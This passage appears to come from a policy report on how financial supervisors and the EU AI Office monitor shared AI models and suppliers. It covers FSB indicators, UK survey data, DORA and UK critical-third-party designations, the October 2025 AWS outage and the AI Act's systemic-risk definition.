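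The FSB found that many authorities ask firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers. Only a few ask how critical those systems are, and few collect information on whether AI makes firms' market behaviour more alike. Some of these ask firms to rank herding and common models against other AI risks. A bank can only guess at the answer, because its records don't show how its errors correlate with other banks' errors.

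Firms are inconsistent even in reporting who made a model. When they buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as "internally developed". If ten banks adapted the same foundation model and four reported it as internally developed, a regulator would count only six banks that depend on an outside model. This undercount matters because copies that different firms adapt can still share errors, as Krishnan and colleagues' hiring experiment suggests.

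Surveys also generally leave out the AI suppliers, many of which fall outside financial regulation, even though suppliers know the most about which products run on which models.

Authorities try to fill these gaps by talking to firms. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, launched a forum on AI with firms and academics in 2020. The Bank now runs an AI Consortium for similar discussions. In such meetings, firms can explain how they use a model and what they would do without it, which they cannot do on a tick-box form. But the FSB notes that firms may hold back details in front of others, and that authorities find these exercises costly and hard to repeat in the same form. Discussions with a small number of firms may also identify a problem without showing how widespread it is.

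### What proxy indicators can reveal

The FSB divides its suggested indicators into direct measures of a weakness and proxies for it. Authorities can measure some forms of dependence directly, for example by counting the critical services that rely on one supplier. The FSB offers only proxies for correlated market behaviour, because direct measures, such as stress test results or data on how AI models interact, do not yet exist. In 2017, the FSB had already described how difficult this risk is to monitor.

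| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of institutions using each widely used model, with its features and training data | Which models could carry one fault to many institutions | How important each use is, and whether rival models make the same errors |
| Statistical links between AI use and volatile or correlated prices | Whether markets with heavy AI use behave differently | Whether AI caused the difference |
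| How much autonomy AI has in key markets | Where no person would interrupt a joint reaction | Whether the systems would react alike |
| Share of AI applications that come from third parties | How far the sector relies on outsiders | Whether those outsiders all build on one model |
| Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or closely connected ones | Where an outage would do the most damage | Similar errors in products from unconnected suppliers |
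| AI patents, job advertisements and technology spending | How fast firms are adopting AI | Which models they use |

For shared models, the number of institutions using each one is the most useful of these. Suppose that 60 of 100 banks use model A, 20 use model B and 20 use model C. About 43.4% of pairs of banks then share a model. Suppose also that each bank's AI has a 1% chance of failing badly in a year, and that the correlation between two banks' failures is 0.2 if they share a model and 0 otherwise. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.434 × 0.2, or about 0.087. With that average in place of r, the formula for a group of firms gives a variance of about 9.5 in the number of failures per year, compared with 0.99 if all failures were independent.

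If different models also have some errors in common, so that the correlation between banks with different models is 0.05 instead of 0, the variance rises to about 12.3, even though no bank has changed its model. A survey can supply the 43%, but not the correlations, which are invented here. To estimate the correlations, an authority would have to test the models on financial tasks, much as Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers on public leaderboards, and then check the results against real failures.

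A simple count also gives every use equal weight. If sixty banks use one model to draft emails and ten use another to release payments, the email model ranks higher, though a fault in the payment model could do far more harm. The FSB suggests other measures that would help correct this, including the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI and the share of the sector's assets they hold. It also suggests tracking how many of firms' ordinary third-party applications rely on AI, which could reveal dependence that a firm does not think of as AI use.

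Statistical links between AI use and prices are harder to interpret. Traders might adopt AI first in markets that are already volatile, so a regulator could find that AI use and volatility go together even if AI had no effect. Sudden events help with this problem, and the FSB cites research on ChatGPT outages as an early example of a promising method. The FSB also acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, but this is only weakly reassuring because few authorities collect the data that would show such an effect.

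### How much UK firms depend on outside suppliers

The UK has some of the richest public data on these questions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, is the fourth in a series. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the survey's main results, and the FSB gives some of the earlier figures.

| Result | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
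|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems that come from third parties | – | 35% | 53% |

"Highly material" systems are those that firms consider most important. In 2024, only 16% of third-party systems were highly material, while 35% of highly material systems came from third parties, as the table shows. Out of every 100 AI systems that year, about 33 came from third parties, about 15 were highly material, and about five were both. By 2026, third parties provided more than half of highly material systems.

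None of this shows whether firms share suppliers or whether their suppliers use the same models. Firms' answers about their main providers are better evidence. The three most common model providers made up 18% of those named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. In 2026, the top three cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. A cloud outage could therefore cut off many firms' access to AI at once, even if they used different models.

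Another 2026 survey of AI in finance, from Cambridge, found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI. If 76% of firms use one supplier, about 58% of pairs of firms share it (0.76 × 0.76). But OpenAI offers several models, and one firm may use them to write code while another uses them to answer customers. The figure is a reason to ask next which version each firm uses and for what.

In the UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. DIGIT's figures show that no more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to in the following year. A wave of selling by fully autonomous agents therefore looks unlikely to start inside these firms soon, but it could still start with agents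 that belong to their customers or to firms the regulators don't supervise.

Human approval of trades gives less protection when several firms' systems share a fault. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. It also points out that a supplier's faulty update could cause several institutions' trading systems to miscalculate risk at the same time. Traders at each firm would still approve every order, but they would be relying on the same incorrect risk estimates.

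Firms may not be able to tell regulators much about such faults. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of respondents reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Banks' survey answers therefore often summarize what their suppliers told them.

The survey sample was also small, with 196 responses, and only 105 firms completed the full version with the questions on agents. The two regulators caution that changes in the respondents and scope limit comparisons between years, so the rise from 35% to 53% may partly reflect who took part. A Swiss survey that the FSB cites suggests that smaller firms deserve particular attention because many rely entirely on outside providers for AI.

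### How the European Systemic Risk Board issues a warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors to look for threats to the whole financial system. Under the 2010 regulation that created it, the ESRB can issue a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk. It can also issue a recommendation, which, unlike a warning, requires the authorities that receive it to either act on it or explain why they have not. The ESRB's General Board, which includes the central bank governors, adopts both and decides whether to make them public.

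The ESRB's General Board adopted the warning *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June, and the EU's Official Journal published it three weeks later. It concerns the ability of the most advanced AI models to find and exploit security holes in software. The ESRB writes that human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a hole into a working attack, and that AI models can now do it in minutes or hours. Software makers, by contrast, often get 90 days to fix a hole before anyone discloses it.

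If AI uncovers many serious security holes at once, banks can either test each fix properly and remain exposed in the meantime, or install fixes quickly and risk breaking their own systems. If hundreds of banks rushed to install the same faulty fix, their systems could fail together without any successful attack. The result could resemble the 2024 outage, when a cybersecurity update disabled millions of machines.

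The ESRB lists concentration as one of four areas in which these models weaken the financial sector's defences. Banks depend on a limited number of AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud companies, open-source components and other widely used software. The ESRB also observes that it is hard for a financial institution to know everywhere it uses AI, since it may be using it in customer services, internal agents and suppliers' products. This supports the complaint that firms cannot report dependencies they don't know about.

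The leading AI providers are outside the EU, and the ESRB wants EU institutions to have adequate access to new models so that they can defend themselves as well as foreign rivals can. This access is sensible for each institution, but it could increase concentration. If every bank uses the same few models to search its software, they may all miss the same security flaws. The ESRB does not discuss this possibility.

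The warning is "of a general nature" and addresses EU financial authorities broadly, without naming any that must reply. All ESRB members "should consider" what the models mean for the firms they oversee, and supervisors should make sure that boards take the risk seriously and plan their responses. The ESRB is clearer about its own task, which is to monitor how the financial sector uses these models and reassess the situation every quarter. No authority in the FSB's survey collected data on AI that often, so some of the quarterly assessments may have to use old figures.

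Two other examples show how an alert can lead to action. In 2021 the ESRB recommended a coordinated EU response to major cyber incidents, and the authorities then set up a framework for sharing information and coordinating during them. The ECB, as a banking supervisor, gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October 2026 to produce plans for dealing with the new cyber threats. It can follow up with a bank that submits a poor plan, which the ESRB cannot do because it does not supervise individual banks.

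The ESRB's warning covers only models that can affect cyber attack or defence, which is its main limitation for anyone concerned with shared errors. It does not cover a model that gives hundreds of lenders the same wrong assessment of a borrower, unless that model also helps someone attack or defend a computer system.

In December 2025, the ESRB's scientific advisers published a broader report on AI and systemic risk (ESRB, 2025), which examines how features of AI could create such risk and what regulation and supervision could do about it. In it, Cecchetti and colleagues justify looking at the whole problem early, despite the uncertainty about AI's economic effects, because finance tends to adopt new technology so intensively. But the June warning cites a separate ESRB note on cyber capabilities as its analytical basis. Cyber attacks were the more urgent problem, and the ESRB had concrete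 evidence of what the models could do, whereas it had no comparable demonstration of shared errors.

### Advice to firms and reports to governments

In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed twelve "sound practices" for the boards and senior managers of financial institutions that adopt AI. According to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, four concern governance across the organisation, six concern risks at different stages of developing and using AI, and two cover cyber, technology and supplier risks. The FSB invited comments until 22 July and asked, among other things, whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI.

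These practices are mostly microprudential in Borio's sense, because they help each firm control its own risks. Better record-keeping at each bank would make it easier to map dependencies across the sector. But if every bank followed all twelve practices and chose the same well-tested model, each could justify its choice to its board, and the sector would still have a common point of failure. Somebody has to combine the banks' records and decide how much shared dependence is too much.

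The FSB cannot impose that decision because its charter makes its work non-binding. It has to persuade governments and national regulators instead. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 in August 2026. By then, stretched valuations and cyber weaknesses were prominent among the AI concerns that the FSB and other bodies had raised. Governments could act on both without learning which firms share a model.

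The ECB's latest research, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), examines how banks and asset managers use AI and how changes at other businesses could affect them. EconoTimes reports that the study developed an indicator of companies' exposure to AI's opportunities and risks, and found a sizeable share of companies exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. Such an indicator can help a bank or supervisor judge which borrowers AI might strengthen or ruin, but it does not measure whether those borrowers' AI systems would fail together.

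Weistroffer's study also had the data problems that the FSB had described a year earlier. The surveys it drew on used different definitions, populations and questions, so their results were not directly comparable. According to EconoTimes, the study recommends that authorities collect better information on how firms use AI, oversee critical suppliers more closely, and adapt market safeguards and their own supervisory skills to the new risks. The ECB published a separate study of AI and cybersecurity in the same *Financial Stability Review*, which suggests that it treats the two subjects as distinct.

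The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee publishes its view of financial risks twice a year. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* links the growing abilities of AI agents to "deeper interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers". It adds that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The report is one of the clearest official statements of the problem. The Bank and the FCA had published their survey a month earlier, so the committee had recent figures on suppliers and autonomy, but the survey does not measure how similarly firms' agents behave.

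The main US body with a comparable role is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It first listed AI as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. In December 2025 it announced a working group to study both AI's risks and how it could make finance more resilient. The council can recommend action to its member agencies, but those agencies supervise the firms. No one can see a pattern that crosses the agencies' jurisdictions unless they share compatible data.

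### The argument over technology-neutral rules

Financial authorities generally prefer technology-neutral rules, which set the same requirements whatever tools a firm uses. For example, a rule that a bank must keep making payments when a supplier fails applies whether the supplier provides a cloud service or a foundation model. Authorities the FSB interviewed planned to keep this approach unless AI-specific rules became necessary, and they were confident they could still monitor AI's risks.

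Such rules are consistent and do not go out of date when the technology changes. Regulators also do not have to define AI. Some authorities in the FSB's survey used the OECD's definition or the one in the EU's AI Act, others had their own, and a few had none. A strict rule for "AI systems" might miss a simple statistical model that thousands of lenders share, even though its errors could be just as correlated.

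However, some authorities told the FSB that neutral rules can make it hard to assess risks that AI increases, such as decisions that nobody can explain and third-party models whose training is secret. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* goes much further, arguing that the traditional incentives of regulation do not work on AI because it is not motivated by bonuses or punishment. It also argues that AI systems learn from one another's decisions, and that the resulting feedback loops could cause runs and crises through channels that people cannot observe in real time.

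The argument about incentives is weaker than it sounds, because regulators fine firms and discipline managers, who respond to penalties even if their software does not. A bank that expects a penalty has a reason to limit what its AI agents can do. The argument about hidden feedback is harder to answer. A penalty works only if someone can trace the harm to a firm, and when many agents react to one another, each firm may have followed its rules. An annual survey would also be too slow to catch a feedback loop that forms in minutes.

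Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the FCA published its review of AI in retail finance in July, after members of Parliament criticised UK regulators over AI.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Rules can work without mentioning a specific technology, even though supervisors need records that identify the AI model to see whether firms share one. Suppose ten banks each report a "supplier software error" in the same week. If the form has no space for the model and version, their supervisor cannot tell whether the ten errors have one cause. Many authorities in the FSB's survey collected general data on incidents and suppliers that included AI cases, but found it hard to pick those cases out. Adding the missing fields would leave the rules technology-neutral, and some authorities told the FSB that they were considering AI-specific data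 collection of this kind.

### What financial authorities can see and do

Financial authorities come closer to meeting the mandate requirement for a watcher than the other three requirements, at least within their own sector. Governments created the ESRB and similar bodies to look for risks that no single firm can see, and shared models are clearly such a risk. Supervisors also have a limited view across firms, because they can put the same questions to many institutions and, in some countries, require answers. However, they rarely ask which model each product uses, and the answers are often a year or more old.

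Measurement is the weakest point. Authorities can estimate concentration among AI suppliers, and the FSB reports that they have made more progress on this than on any other AI-related vulnerability. But it found little evidence that they study in depth whether firms could replace one AI service with another. Without such study, a supervisor might be reassured by a bank's plan to switch suppliers in an emergency, even if the replacement runs on the same model or every other bank plans to switch to it at the same time.

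The FSB can advise and the ESRB can warn, while a supervisor such as the ECB can impose requirements on the banks it oversees. Authorities have less power over AI developers, unless the law lets them designate developers as critical suppliers and oversee them directly.

All of these powers and duties apply only within finance. Suppose an update makes a widely used model misread dates, and clinics and travel agencies notice errors on Monday, four days before banks use the same model to process a large batch of payments. The early errors would be valuable evidence for a central bank, but clinics have no reason to report them to one. The FSB encourages financial regulators to share data with each other, and suggests that exchanging information with authorities outside finance could also help. It leaves that exchange to national authorities, and there is no common procedure for it.

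Financial authorities have a reason to look beyond the AI that banks themselves use. A bank that uses no AI may still lend to hundreds of companies that rely on one model. If the model fails, several borrowers could miss their repayments at the same time, and a survey of the bank's own AI use would not have revealed the danger. But financial authorities are concerned only with financial consequences. If a shared model led hospitals to miss the same illness in thousands of patients and no bank or insurer came under strain, a financial stability authority would have no duty to notice.

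## Direct supervision of the technology suppliers that banks share

The authority that licenses a bank can inspect it and give it orders. The company that runs the bank's computers needs no such licence, so for a long time most supervisors could only tell each bank to choose its suppliers carefully. But one supplier can harm many banks at once, even if each bank chose carefully. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial authorities direct powers over a small number of suppliers, which UK law calls "critical third parties". When the EU named its first such suppliers, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that regulators were worried about an outage at a company that many banks use.

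### How the EU chooses its critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) and report it to the authorities. Each register covers only one firm, but three EU-level authorities (for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets) collect the registers and can see which suppliers serve the most firms.

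ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the next steps. The authorities worked with national supervisors to assess how critical each supplier was. The act sets four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers use it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. The authorities then notified the suppliers they judged critical, considered their replies, and published a list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025.

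The registers are better evidence than a voluntary survey because the law requires them and they list suppliers by name. They can also reveal indirect dependence, since firms must record the main subcontractors behind their most important services. However, the standard form that the EU adopted in 2024 has categories for cloud software and data analysis but none for AI models. If a bank buys a fraud-detection tool that runs on an AI lab's model, the lab may appear as a subcontractor, but the form has no field for the model or its version.

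The list has gaps even for ordinary technology. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, argued that some suppliers missing from the list could meet the four criteria, and pointed to a global outage on the day the list was published. The outage was at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and is not on the list. Morgan Lewis suggested that supervisors could reach such companies indirectly, by examining how the designated suppliers manage their subcontractors.

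### How the UK chooses its critical suppliers

In the UK, HM Treasury, a government department, can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. By law, the Treasury must consider how much firms' essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It usually acts on recommendations from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, but it can also act without them.

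HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* sets out the procedure. After receiving a recommendation, the Treasury talks to the supplier and the regulators and considers the evidence. The supplier can then make formal representations. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Treasury has three months after that to decide. If the Treasury goes ahead, it tells the supplier which services count as "material", because more detailed rules apply to those, and then names the supplier publicly in regulations. The process takes about six months.

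The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to designated suppliers, and there were none for the first 18 months. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the first four, with effect from 13 July 2026: the Europe, Middle East and Africa companies of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, Microsoft's Irish operating company and Oracle's UK company. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg L.P., Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK.

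UK regulators will soon have better evidence for their recommendations. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and their use of third parties. HSF Kramer (2026) expects these reports to help identify further candidates. The regulators are also asking suppliers that consider themselves likely candidates for data on their income from systemic services (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). They want this data so they can work out how to charge for oversight, but it could also show how much the financial sector depends on each supplier.

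### Why no AI developer is on either list

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) gives only company names, so the groups below reflect each company's main business.

| Main business | EU list, November 2025 | UK list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
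| Telecoms and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
| IT services and business software | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| AI models | None | None |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on either list. Both lists include Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models, but the UK designated them as cloud providers. Their cloud businesses, like Amazon's, also rent out models, including some from other developers. Supervisors can therefore examine the cloud service through which many banks use a model without having direct authority over the company that trained it.

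In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the UK Treasury and financial regulators, said in its report on AI in financial services that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers under the regime. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first designations by the end of the year. It met that deadline but designated only cloud companies. In July the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the first four designations and said that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, a much weaker demand than the committee had made in January.

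The EU may act first. Seyfferth reported in December 2026, in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, that European supervisors expect DORA to bring AI companies under direct supervision. They would not need a new law, because DORA's definition of ICT services is broad enough to include access to a model over the internet. UK law does not limit how many suppliers can be designated, though the Treasury intends to designate only a few.

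The test itself may delay designation. A supplier counts as more critical if its customers would struggle to replace it, which makes sense for outages. A bank that can switch AI models in a day has some protection if the first goes offline, so the developer looks less critical. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that switching may do little to correct a wrong answer, so the test could underrate the developers whose faults are hardest to avoid.

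DORA already has some effect on AI developers, even though they are not on the list. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advises developers that supply financial firms to expect more questions about cybersecurity, governance and subcontractors, because banks must pass the act's requirements on through their contracts. This could improve each contract, but a bank that learns something worrying about a model has no contractual duty to share it with the developer's other customers.

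### What designated suppliers have to test and report

The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* says that suppliers must identify and manage the risks to their systemic services, meaning those whose failure could threaten financial stability. They must also communicate openly and promptly with regulators and the firms that rely on them. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists four more specific requirements that regulators can set:

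- Suppliers test how they would cope with severe but plausible disruptions.
- They assess their own compliance and give the results to the regulators.
- They report a major incident in phases, to the regulators and to the affected firms.
- They cooperate when regulators call for a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert.

Customers may not see everything the regulators see. The regulators received 62 responses when they consulted on these rules, and Financial News reports that suppliers and financial firms often disagreed. Suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while firms wanted suppliers to share more information. Firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The Treasury stresses that designation is not a judgement on the quality or security of a service.

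EU authorities can request information, inspect a supplier's premises, make recommendations and impose penalties, according to Infrastructure Brief. The act allows daily fines of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, if the supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. It does not allow fines for rejecting a recommendation, but the supplier must explain why it did so, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service.

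That last resort is hard to use, since a supplier is designated partly because banks cannot easily do without it. PwC Legal (2026) found that, as of July, the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any designated supplier.

### The cloud outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) showed how one supplier can disrupt many unrelated organisations. Amazon traced the fault to an automated system that manages the internet addresses of a database service. Two parts of that system interfered with each other and left an address record empty, so other computers could not find the database. AWS services that relied on the database then failed, and recovery took most of the day. The fault was in Virginia, but it disrupted online services at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK.

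Neither the EU nor the UK had designated any supplier by then. If AWS had been under the UK regime, it would have had to send regulators an initial report, updates and a final account of the cause, and keep the affected banks informed. The regulators could have compared those reports with the banks' own and asked whether the banks' backup plans depended on the same part of AWS. Afterwards, they could have required AWS to rehearse a similar failure and show that it could contain one.

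None of this would have made the outage easier to notice, since customers saw it within minutes. Direct supervision is more useful for finding the common cause, coordinating the response and preventing a repeat. There is plenty of such work to do, since third parties account for about a third of failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

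### Suppliers in other countries

The outage also raises a question of jurisdiction, because the AWS entity on both lists is a Luxembourg company, while the faulty system was in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts that listing European subsidiaries gives EU regulators enough control over American cloud providers. DORA partly addresses this by allowing financial firms to keep using a designated supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. Supervisors then have a company to deal with, but the engineers and systems they need to examine may still be abroad.

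In January 2026, the UK regulators and the three EU authorities signed a memorandum of understanding on coordinating their oversight and sharing information. Five corporate groups are on both lists, so the two sides could compare what each group tells them and avoid asking for the same tests twice. But the memorandum covers only suppliers within these regimes and cannot extend either side's legal powers. If a British bank and a German bank reported similar errors from the same AI model, the memorandum would not give either side authority over the model's developer.

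US regulators have had comparable powers for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a federal banking agency can examine the services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The agency does not have to designate the company first, so an examiner could start with one bank's contract, without showing that a failure would threaten the whole financial system. But the act describes clerical, bookkeeping and statistical work, so it is a less certain basis for examining a general-purpose AI model, especially one that the bank uses through another company's software.

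### A model that stays online and gives wrong answers

Suppose 40 banks use the same AI model, accessed through a designated cloud company, to review alerts about suspicious payments. Each bank has 10,000 alerts a month, and the model wrongly dismisses 2% of them. The developer then updates the model, and the error rate rises to 2.5%. Across the 40 banks, the model now wrongly dismisses 2,000 more alerts a month, though the service never goes offline.

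If each bank has staff check a random sample of 200 alerts a month, it should expect to find four errors before the update and five afterwards. That difference is too small to notice, because even at the old error rate a bank would find five or more errors in about 37% of months. Combining the banks' samples would make the increase detectable. The expected number of errors among 8,000 alerts rises from 160 to 200, and at the old rate chance alone would produce 200 or more in only about one month in a thousand.

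The cloud company might have nothing to report. UK rules define an incident as an event that seriously disrupts a systemic service or seriously harms the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' data and other assets. In this case, the service runs normally and nobody has stolen or altered any data. A lawyer might argue that a wrong decision in a bank's records damages the integrity of those records, but someone would have to find the error first. The cloud company might not be able to find it, since it does not know which alerts the banks should have pursued.

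Supervising a service's behaviour differs from supervising its availability. A supplier can measure on its own whether a service is online, and everyone can agree on the result, but whether an answer is right depends on the task. The same change might make a model worse at judging payments and better at answering customers. Financial supervisors therefore have a good reason to leave much of the checking to banks, but the example shows why checks at individual banks can fail.

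UK regulators may be able to do more with their existing rules, which require suppliers to manage changes to their systemic services. If access to a model were one of those services, a regulator could ask for evidence of how an update affected the model's answers. The supplier could run the same financial test questions before and after each update and tell its customers what changed. Regulators could also collect the results of banks' spot checks, labelled with the model version. The Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests, which could examine how firms react when their AI systems behave unexpectedly.

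Supervisors' questions about AI have so far concentrated on security. On 31 July 2026, the three EU authorities published a statement on cyber risks from the most advanced models, summarised by EIOPA (2026), the insurance and pensions authority. Pinsent Masons reports that the authorities had begun asking some designated suppliers how they assess and reduce those risks. According to Linklaters, the answers will help the authorities decide what to examine next. These questions can help supervisors find shared vulnerabilities, but a supplier could answer all of them without mentioning an update that had made a model less accurate.

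### How supplier oversight meets the four requirements

The EU regime gives supervisors a better view across firms than any AI survey does, because its registers cover many firms and name their suppliers. That view could improve further if the standard form had a field for the foundation model behind each service. The UK will have less information until its new reporting rules take effect. Neither regime regularly receives results showing how often a model is wrong at different banks.

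Authorities can also measure the risk of outages better than the risk of errors. The criteria help them judge how many important firms would suffer if a supplier stopped working and how hard that supplier would be to replace, but do not measure how similar two suppliers' mistakes are.

Both regimes have an explicit mandate to look for common dependence, which most firm-level supervision lacks. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight covers only the resilience of the services suppliers provide to UK financial firms. If regulators found a fault in a model used by both banks and hospitals, they would have the power to address only the problem at the banks. A developer with thousands of customers in medicine and none in finance would fall outside the UK regime.

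The main advantage of direct supervision over surveys and warnings is that it gives authorities the power to act. UK regulators can make and enforce rules for a designated supplier, and EU authorities can inspect one and put pressure on its customers. These powers apply to an AI developer only once it has been designated. Until then, financial authorities have to work through banks and cloud companies, and leave powers over the models to AI regulators.

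## The EU AI Office and the national AI safety institutes

In the EU, the AI Office holds those powers, as the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It deals with developers directly, whether their customers are banks, hospitals or travel agencies, so it isn't confined to one sector as financial authorities are. But the strictest rules it enforces apply only to models with "systemic risk", so the legal definition of that term determines how much of the correlated-risk problem the AI Office has to examine.

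### What the law means by systemic risk

The European Commission's text of Article 3 sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
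- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through downstream providers to deployers.

An update that makes a widely used model misread dates can meet the market impact condition through the model's reach alone, and the fault would spread through every product that relies on the model. But weaker models also misread dates, probably more often, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. All three conditions must hold, so wide use cannot make up for failing the one about capabilities.

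The condition about spread suits a fault or security weakness, which passes down the value chain from a developer to its customers. It suits the case where pension agents all sell the same fund less well, because the damage passes from one investor to another through the price. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) describes the Act's focus as "vertical", meaning that it is on how a model spreads into the services built on it.

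The Act's preamble is broader. In the online edition published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Recital 110 mentions bias that could harm whole communities and chain reactions that could affect "an entire domain activity". A failure of payment checks at every bank would fit that description. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot remove a condition from a definition.

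### How the number of business users affects a model's status

The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, doubts that the amount of computation is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of risk. A small model used in thousands of hospital systems could fall below the threshold, while a huge model with few users would exceed it.

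The Commission can correct for this by designating a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists seven criteria, two of which concern reach. These are the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume that the market impact is high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption settles only one criterion, so a popular model does not automatically gain systemic-risk status.

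The count can also miss businesses that use a model through another company's product. Suppose a developer sells a model to three software companies, and each builds it into a product for 4,000 clinics. On a plain reading, the model has three registered business users, though 12,000 clinics depend on it. The figure of 10,000 also does not reflect what customers do with the model or whether they could manage without it.

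The number of businesses using a model can bring it under the stricter rules, but does not widen what its developer must assess. The developer must look for systemic risks, which are still defined on the basis of high-impact capabilities. The simultaneous failure of those businesses therefore need not be among the risks under review.

Hacker and colleagues point out that if "most advanced" means the leading models at any given time, an older model could lose its systemic-risk status when rivals overtake it, even though it has the same customers. It might also become less safe, because its developer gives it fewer security fixes. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a fairly stable threshold, but the Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level of capability. A bank that keeps an old model because replacing it is expensive could end up depending on one that the AI Office watches less closely.

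By contrast, the Digital Services Act imposes its systemic-risk duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology. It also lists discrimination among the risks they must assess.

### Whether errors at scale fall outside the definition

Hacker and colleagues warn that large-scale discrimination and hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, may not count as systemic risks. Biased hiring software existed long before foundation models, so discrimination is not unique to the most advanced models. Hallucinations become less common as models improve. One study they cite found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4.

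They nevertheless conclude that the definition covers large-scale discrimination. They argue that a risk can be specific to advanced models in degree, even if weaker models also pose it. For example, the official list of risks for developers includes help with chemical and biological weapons, although weaker models can also give some help. The most advanced models are also likely to have more uses and more users, so the same bias does more damage. Biased hiring affects the EU market because it keeps qualified people out of jobs and lowers productivity.

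They do not extend this argument to hallucinations, because error rates fall as models advance. But total harm also depends on how much a model is used. If an older model answers 10 million questions a month and gets 5% wrong, it makes 500,000 errors. A newer model that answers 100 million and gets 3% wrong makes 3 million errors. If wide use can make discrimination a systemic risk, it can probably do the same for errors.

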